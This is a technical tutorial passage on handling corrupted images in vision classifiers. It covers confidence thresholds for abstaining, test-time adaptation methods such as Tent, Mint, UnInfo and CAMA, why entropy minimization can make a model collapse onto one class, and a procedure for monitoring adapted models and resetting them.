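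This rule relies on accurate probabilities. With the teacher targets of 0.99 and 0.01 from the earlier example, a student trained with forward KL gives the smudge 0.70 and abstains. One trained with reverse KL gives 0.86 and answers, although it will be right only 70% of the time. The team therefore needs labelled corrupted images to check how often predictions made with 0.8 confidence are correct.

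In the following invented results, a classifier answers when its confidence is at least 0.8. Each severity has 500 labelled images, and costs are per 1,000 images.

| Severity | Accuracy if it always answers (%) | Share answered with the rule (%) | Accuracy on those answered (%) | Cost, always answering | Cost with the rule | Cost, always checking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 800 | 670 | 2,000 |
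| 2 | 88 | 88 | 93 | 1,200 | 856 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 91 | 2,000 | 1,208 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 61 | 35 | 84 | 3,900 | 1,860 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 34 | 12 | 55 | 6,600 | 2,300 | 2,000 |

Up to severity 3, the confidence rule clearly saves money. At severity 5 it costs more than checking every image by hand, because the model is wrong on nearly half of the images it is still confident about. The model should abstain on all images at that level. The result at severity 4 is uncertain because the model answered only 175 of the 500 images. Its accuracy on those was 84%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true figure could be below the required 80%. The team should label more images at severity 4 before relying on the model there.

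A limit based on severity works only if the system can measure or estimate the damage. The file or camera provides some measures, such as JPEG quality or sensor gain. For blur or fog, the system needs a separate estimate, which the team also has to test.

The confidence rule can also fail on a corruption missing from the images used to set it, since a model may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar damage. The validation groups left out of training are the right place to check for this. If answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 90% of the time under familiar corruptions but 60% under a new one, a higher cut-off may help only if the model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones.

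## Adapting at test time to a corruption nobody trained for

A deployed model may receive images with a corruption that nobody simulated during training. It has no clean versions of these images, so a teacher can't produce targets from clean views. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model as the corrupted images arrive, using only its outputs on them.

If a team can simulate the new corruption in software, adding it to stored clean images and training with a frozen teacher as before is a better option. Test-time adaptation is for corruption that the team can't simulate or doesn't have time to train on.

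### Learning from the model's own confidence

The standard starting point is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues proposed in 2021. Tent makes the model's predictions more certain by lowering their entropy, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapt in the Wild*. For each batch, it recomputes the means and variances that the normalization layers use, then takes one gradient step on those layers' scales and shifts. All other weights stay fixed.

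The entropy loss does not depend on the correct label. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the leading class and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its lead in raw score. Lowering the entropy raises $z$ by an amount proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

| Probability of the leading class | Entropy (nats) | Push on its lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.05 |
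| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.05 |

Tent therefore pushes a prediction of 0.55 towards 1 whether or not it is right. If a noisy photograph shows a fox and the model gives dog 0.55, Tent pushes the fox probability from 0.45 towards zero. A clean-view target of 0.90 for fox would have raised that probability.

Tent can still improve a model because all the images share the same weights. In the table, a prediction of 0.80 produces a gradient more than four times as large as one of 0.55. If the fairly confident predictions are mostly right, the shared update may correct some of the uncertain ones. But the same update spreads errors to other images if corruption has made the model confidently wrong.

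### Agreement between altered copies

MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn proposed in 2022, works on one image at a time. It makes several altered copies of the test image, averages the model's predictions for them and adjusts the model's weights to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the image and restores the original weights, so errors can't build up from one image to the next.

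This loss combines two aims. If $p_i$ is the prediction for copy $i$ of $n$ and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first term on the right is Tent's loss, averaged over the copies. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from AugMix, which measures disagreement between the copies. For example, if fox gets a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on another, the average is 0.6. The entropy of that average is 0.673, of which 0.468 is uncertainty (the first term) and 0.205 is disagreement (the second).

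The disagreement term resembles consistency training, but every copy comes from the same damaged image. Rotating a blurred photograph gives another blurred photograph, and the model can make the same prediction for both and still be wrong.

The approach has brought only small gains on corrupted images with CLIP. A related method, TPT, lowers the same kind of averaged entropy by adjusting the text prompt instead of the encoder. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) measured 24.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C with TPT and 24.5% without adaptation. TPT is also slow. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) found that it processed 1.8 images per second using 64 copies of each, while the unadapted model processed 300.

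### How corruption compresses CLIP's embeddings

CLIP's zero-shot classification works only if images of different classes have clearly different embeddings, and corruption makes them more alike.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured the effect with the between-class variance,

$$V=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert\bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, $\bar z$ the average of all embeddings and $C$ the number of classes. They computed it on CIFAR-100 for clean images and for 15 corruptions at five severities. Its correlation with accuracy over these 76 settings was 0.98. The variance within each class shrank too, so corruption drew all the images together.

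Their explanation starts from the fact that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. If the encoder registers the fog in a picture, the fog takes up part of that fixed length and leaves less for the content. In their simplified model with two classes,

$$V=\frac{\text{content}}{\text{content}+\text{background}+s^2(\text{shared shift}+\text{noise})},$$

where each word stands for the squared size of that part of the features and $s$ is the severity. Suppose content and background are both 4. On clean images, $V$ is 0.5. If corruption adds a shared shift of 12 and noise of 4, $V$ falls to 4/24, or 0.17. The within-class variance, which counts background and noise, falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

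Adachi and colleagues measured how spread out the embeddings are with a uniformity loss, which needs no labels. The loss is the average of $e^{-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2}$ over pairs of embeddings, so it is 1 when all the embeddings are identical and smaller when they are spread out. The next table shows their results for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, with the corrupted images at severity 5.

| Images | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (nats) | Uniformity loss |
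|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 67.0 | 0.748 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-A (clean photographs chosen to be hard) | 32.9 | 1.220 | 0.538 |
| Brightness | 54.8 | 1.061 | 0.601 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 3.773 | 0.855 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 23.1 | 2.395 | 0.715 |

The hard photographs halve CLIP's accuracy but barely compress its embeddings, so compression is a sign of corruption in particular. A team can measure compression on unlabelled images.

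When Adachi and colleagues added the name of the corruption to CLIP's class descriptions, average accuracy fell from 23.1% to 22.7%. When they used CLIP to classify the corruption itself, it was correct on 23.5% of images.

### How a skew becomes a collapse

Compressed embeddings tend to lie closest to the same few class descriptions, so predictions concentrate in those classes. Entropy minimization then makes these predictions more certain, which leaves the model more skewed toward those classes when it processes the next batch.

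Kang and Guo derive both steps. In the first, they assume that all the image embeddings lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, and that the class description closest to that direction leads the next one by $\rho$ in cosine similarity. If $\rho>2\varepsilon$, the average probability of the leading class is at least

$$1-(K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature. With $K=10$, $\tau=0.01$, $\rho=0.10$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the bound is 0.98.

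The second step assumes that every image in a batch already has the same leading class. An image's entropy is the average of $-\ln p_c$ over the classes $c$, weighted by their probabilities $p_c$, so it can't be smaller than $-\ln$ of the largest probability. If the average entropy over the batch is $L$, the average probability of the leading class is therefore at least $e^{-L}$. This lower bound is about 0.90 for an average entropy of 0.1 and 0.99 for 0.01.

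The first result describes an extreme that real embeddings don't seem to reach. Kang and Guo measured an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between noisy CIFAR-10 images, up from 0.79 between clean ones. At 0.92, a typical embedding is about 0.29 from the central direction, so for the result to apply, the leading class description would have to be ahead of the others by more than 0.57 in similarity. CLIP's similarities to different class descriptions are normally much closer together. The theory explains the direction of the effect, but the evidence that the effect occurs comes from experiments.

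Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven models of the CLIP type and called a run collapsed if more than half of the images were assigned to one class. Six of the seven models collapsed on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. In the collapsed runs, the most commonly predicted class received between 61% and 96% of the images on average, depending on the model, although its true share was 10%. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the share was 80%, and accuracy fell from 43.7% to 23.1%. On Gaussian noise, the model eventually assigned every image to one class.

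Tent raised the same model's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 62.0%, but this average hides a fall from 44.7% to 24.0% on noise, which was offset by a gain from 76.5% to 84.8% on weather.

But compression isn't the only cause of collapse. When Adachi and colleagues minimized entropy alone, average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 0.22%. It fell to 0.70% even on brightness, which compresses the embeddings only slightly. They trained small matrices added to the attention layers instead of normalization scales and shifts, and used a different set of CLIP weights. How quickly entropy minimization fails evidently depends on which weights it can change and how fast it can change them.

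### The same failure in medical images

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sequence in an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to detect breast tumours in microscope images from one hospital. Images from other hospitals differed in staining, scanners and laboratory procedures. The table gives the share of images in the class that the model over-predicted, and includes two cases from ImageNet-C.

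| Test images | Class | True share (%) | Predicted before (%) | Predicted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

At hospital 5, adaptation led the model to call every image normal, although half of them contained tumours. Its predictions were already skewed towards normal before adaptation, so the team could have spotted the problem in advance. At hospital 4, the predictions were less skewed to begin with, and the skew shrank during adaptation. Four cases are too few to establish how much skew is too much, but they are some reason to check the share of images the model assigns to each class before the first update.

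The check requires some idea of the true share of images in each class. In a screening programme where 85% of images are normal, a model that labels 85% of them normal may be working well.

Nielen and colleagues' remedy, DSBR, gives more weight to images whose predicted class has been rare recently. If $\hat P_k$ is the recent share of predictions for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes, an image predicted as class $k$ gets the weight $1/(K\hat P_k)$. When 85% of images are predicted "normal" and the rest "tumour", each "normal" image has a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" image has 3.33, so both groups contribute equally. The paper reports that this prevented collapse and matched or beat other methods on four medical collections and ImageNet-C. But equal weight is questionable when one class really is rare, since a few false alarms could then have a large influence.

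### Spreading the embeddings out again

Mint, Bao and colleagues' method, is designed to reverse the compression by raising the between-class variance. Because it has no labels, it uses the model's predictions as the classes. A small batch may contain one image of a class or none, so Mint keeps a running average embedding for each predicted class and averages its gradients over all the batches so far. After each batch, it restores the encoder's original weights but keeps these averages. It also gradually moves each class description towards the average embedding of its class.

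The running averages make Mint suitable for small batches. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy from 35.8% to 43.1% when processing one image at a time and to 44.6% with batches of 200. It took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for unadapted CLIP. But if half of the images are already mislabeled "cat", Mint computes its average for the cat class from those images, and no term in its loss penalizes predicting "cat" too often.

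UnInfo, the method of Adachi and colleagues, pushes all the embeddings in a batch apart by lowering the uniformity loss, without using predicted classes. It minimizes entropy at the same time and adds an averaged teacher. The balance depends on

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i),$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\bar p$ is now the average prediction over the batch. $I$ is high when predictions are individually certain but differ from image to image. The program multiplies the entropy loss by $e^{I-3}$ and divides the uniformity loss by the same number, so it spreads the embeddings first and raises confidence later.

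The constant 3 suits UnInfo's setup of 64-image batches and 1,000 classes. $I$ can't exceed $\ln B$ or $\ln K$, and $\ln B$ is only 2.8 for batches of 16, while $\ln K$ is only 2.3 for ten classes. In either case the factor would stay below 1, so UnInfo would never reach the second stage without a lower constant.

UnInfo improved accuracy at every severity of ImageNet-C. The gain was 0.9 points on clean images, rose to 5.0 at severity 4 and fell to 4.0 at severity 5. An ablation suggests that most of the benefit comes from the teacher:

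| Loss | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 23.1 |
| Entropy | 0.2 |
| Entropy and averaged teacher | 25.5 |
| Entropy, uniformity and teacher | 26.1 |
| The same with automatic balance (UnInfo) | 27.1 |
| $-I$ and averaged teacher | 26.8 |

Replacing entropy and uniformity with $-I$ worked almost as well as the full method. The teacher's success may also depend on the short runs. The teacher is a running average that keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each step, so after the 782 batches of one corruption, the original weights still make up 46% of the average. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, averaged teachers also looked good after one pass but failed on long streams.

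In the same comparison, Mint averaged 29.1% accuracy, higher than UnInfo, but it lowered accuracy on defocus blur from 28.3% to 24.9%. UnInfo beat the unadapted model on every corruption, so a team that can't foresee which corruption it will meet may reasonably prefer UnInfo despite its smaller average gain.

### Controlling the class shares

CAMA, Kang and Guo's own method, acts on the crowding of predictions directly. It minimizes

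$$\frac1B\sum_i H(p_i)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is an estimate of the true class shares. The first term is Tent's loss, and the second penalizes a batch whose average prediction departs from $\pi$. In the worst case, where the model gives every image the same prediction, the loss of Tent is lowest when that prediction puts everything on one class. With $\lambda>1$, CAMA's is lowest when every class keeps some probability.

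CAMA estimates $\pi$ from the first few batches before it changes any of the model's weights. Averaging the model's probabilities would copy the skew into the target, so CAMA uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes. For each image, the top class gets a score of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. CAMA scales each image's scores to add up to 1, averages them over images, and then moves the class averages closer together. It sets $\lambda$ by comparing the gradient sizes of the two terms, with a correction that weakens the second term when the batch is small relative to the number of classes.

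Kang and Guo compared the main methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16 at severity 5. SAR is the earlier version of SAR², described below, and ClipTTA replaces entropy with a loss closer to CLIP's training loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, noise only | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 61.2 | 35.8 | 24.5 |
| Tent | 24.0 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
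| SAR | 54.1 | 67.4 | 41.2 | 29.7 |
| ClipTTA | 55.0 | 68.2 | 40.5 | 29.0 |
| Mint | 64.9 | 73.7 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| CAMA | 71.3 | 79.5 | 48.8 | 34.9 |

CAMA was best on 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The other methods were less reliable across models. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, for example, Mint lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 35.1% to 25.0%, while CAMA raised it to 58.3%. Retuning might narrow the gap, because Kang and Guo kept every method's published settings, and Bao and colleagues had designed and tested Mint on transformers.

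The comparison also favours CAMA because the classes in these benchmarks are about equally common. Using the true class shares for $\pi$ gave 79.6% on CIFAR-10-C, almost the same as with CAMA's estimate, but this mainly shows that the estimate is close to even. The ranking method can't represent a very uneven mix of classes. With ten classes, the top class gets at most 34% of each image's weight, so $\pi$ can't exceed 34% for any class. With two classes, the limit is 67%. If 95% of the scans in a clinic are normal, CAMA would pull the model towards finding disease in at least a third of all scans. A team that knows the real shares should use them for $\pi$ instead.

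### Filtering out unreliable images

SAR², from *Adapt in the Wild*, aims to prevent unstable updates. Niu and colleagues found that Tent fails when a stream mixes several corruptions, when batches are small, or when most images in a batch belong to one class. One cause is batch normalization, which computes its means and variances from the current batch. Models that normalize each image separately were more stable, but they also collapsed under severe corruption. Their gradients grew very large, then shrank almost to zero.

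SAR² makes three changes to Tent:

1. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because some of these produce the large, noisy gradients.
2. It looks for weights where a small change barely raises the loss, so that one bad update does less damage.
3. It keeps a running average of the features for each class. It penalizes correlations between the entries of these averages, and also penalizes a central feature that the classifier assigns confidently to one class.

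Using class averages keeps a common class from counting more just because it has more images. Niu and colleagues report that, with a ResNet-50 that normalizes each image separately, SAR² was 21.9 points more accurate than SAR on streams with uneven classes.

Filtering by entropy doesn't remove confident mistakes, such as a foggy picture that the model confidently labels a geyser. In Kang and Guo's tests, SAR lowered the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-based CLIP model on CIFAR-10-C from 64.2% to 11.9%. The third change is meant to catch such a bias, but they didn't test SAR² on CLIP.

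| Method | Failure it addresses | What it assumes about the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mint | Class averages move together | Predictions are accurate enough to define useful averages; a batch may lack most classes |
| UnInfo | All embeddings move together | Each batch is a random mix |
| CAMA | Predictions crowd into a few classes | Each batch has about the same mix as the first few |
| DSBR | Common predictions dominate the update | Each predicted class should count equally |
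| SAR² | Noisy updates and features biased to one class | A batch may be uneven, because stored averages fill the gaps |

A camera that sees only lorries for ten minutes breaks the assumptions of UnInfo and CAMA. UnInfo would push the lorries' embeddings apart, and CAMA would push the model towards labelling some of them as other vehicles. Kang and Guo handle such streams by storing recent images and mixing them into each batch.

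### Models that answer in words

ClipTTT (2026), which is unrelated to ClipTTA, trains a model at test time to reduce hallucination on corrupted images. Confidence is an especially poor guide here because a model can assign high probability to an answer that comes from its language prior. Lowering the entropy of "the fox is brown" would raise that answer's probability even if the image contained only noise. Using CLIP to score how well a description fits the image avoids that prior, but image compression makes CLIP's scores less informative too. Tests of such methods should therefore use corrupted images whose contents people have checked.

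### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods separately on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They used a Wide ResNet classifier with batch normalization and batches of 200. BN-Adapt recomputes the normalization statistics and does no training. EATA is Tent with two filters and a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

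| Severity | No adaptation (%) | BN-Adapt (%) | Tent (%) | EATA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

Tent gained 13.3 points on average, but BN-Adapt gained 12.2 without minimizing entropy. The new statistics therefore account for about 92% of the benefit. The gain was largest for noise, at 28 points, and smallest for weather, at 5.

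Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already right on at least 90% of images. That model had little left to gain there, and statistics from 200 images are less precise than those from the full training set.

EATA differed from BN-Adapt by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filters left few images to learn from, and their settings make this very likely. One filter rejects any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average prediction is above 0.05. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to 0.1 for every class, so no prediction can have a similarity to it below $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The filter would reject nearly every image after the first batch. With 1,000 classes, the lowest possible similarity is 0.03,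 so the same threshold could let some images through. The result shows the risk of copying settings, but it is weak evidence about EATA itself.

None of the three methods collapsed during a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions without a reset. Tent did collapse when used with CLIP. The 256-batch stream was also much shorter than the 7.5 million images on which Sójka and colleagues saw other methods fail.

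### A rule for adapting, monitoring and resetting

The following procedure combines these findings. The thresholds would need testing for each application.

1. Before release, record how the original model behaves on clean images, including its class shares, average entropy and the average cosine similarity between embeddings. Keep a copy of its weights.
2. When new images depart clearly from those values, label 200 or 300 of them. If the original model is right on about 90%, leave it alone.
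3. If accuracy is poor and the model has batch normalization, recompute the statistics first. This needs large, mixed batches but no training.
4. If that isn't enough, choose a method whose assumption about the classes holds for the stream. Test it on the labelled images and start it only if it clearly beats the original model.
5. Keep the original model running on a sample of the same images.

Step 5 helps distinguish collapse from a real change in what the camera sees. If a herd of deer walks past, both models should predict "deer" more often. If only the adapted model does, it is probably collapsing. Rising similarity between embeddings or a spike in gradient size supports that conclusion. Stable errors, such as two classes that the model swaps, don't show up in any of these signals, so the team should keep labelling a few images.

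The program should restore the original weights in four situations:

- The adapted model's largest class share moves well away from the original model's.
- Its accuracy on recently labelled images falls below the original's.
- The corruption changes or ends, for example because someone cleans the lens.
- The run reaches the longest length that the team has tested.

Carrying an adapted model from one corruption to the next can hurt its performance. When Kang and Guo ran 15 corruptions in sequence without resets, Tent, Mint and BATCLIP (another method for CLIP) lost between 10 and 52 points compared with separate runs, while CAMA lost at most 0.6.

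If the model collapses again soon after a reset, the team should stop adapting it and pass images it is uncertain about to people. The images collected so far will show the team what the damage looks like. Once the team can reproduce that damage on clean photographs, it can return to training with clean targets.
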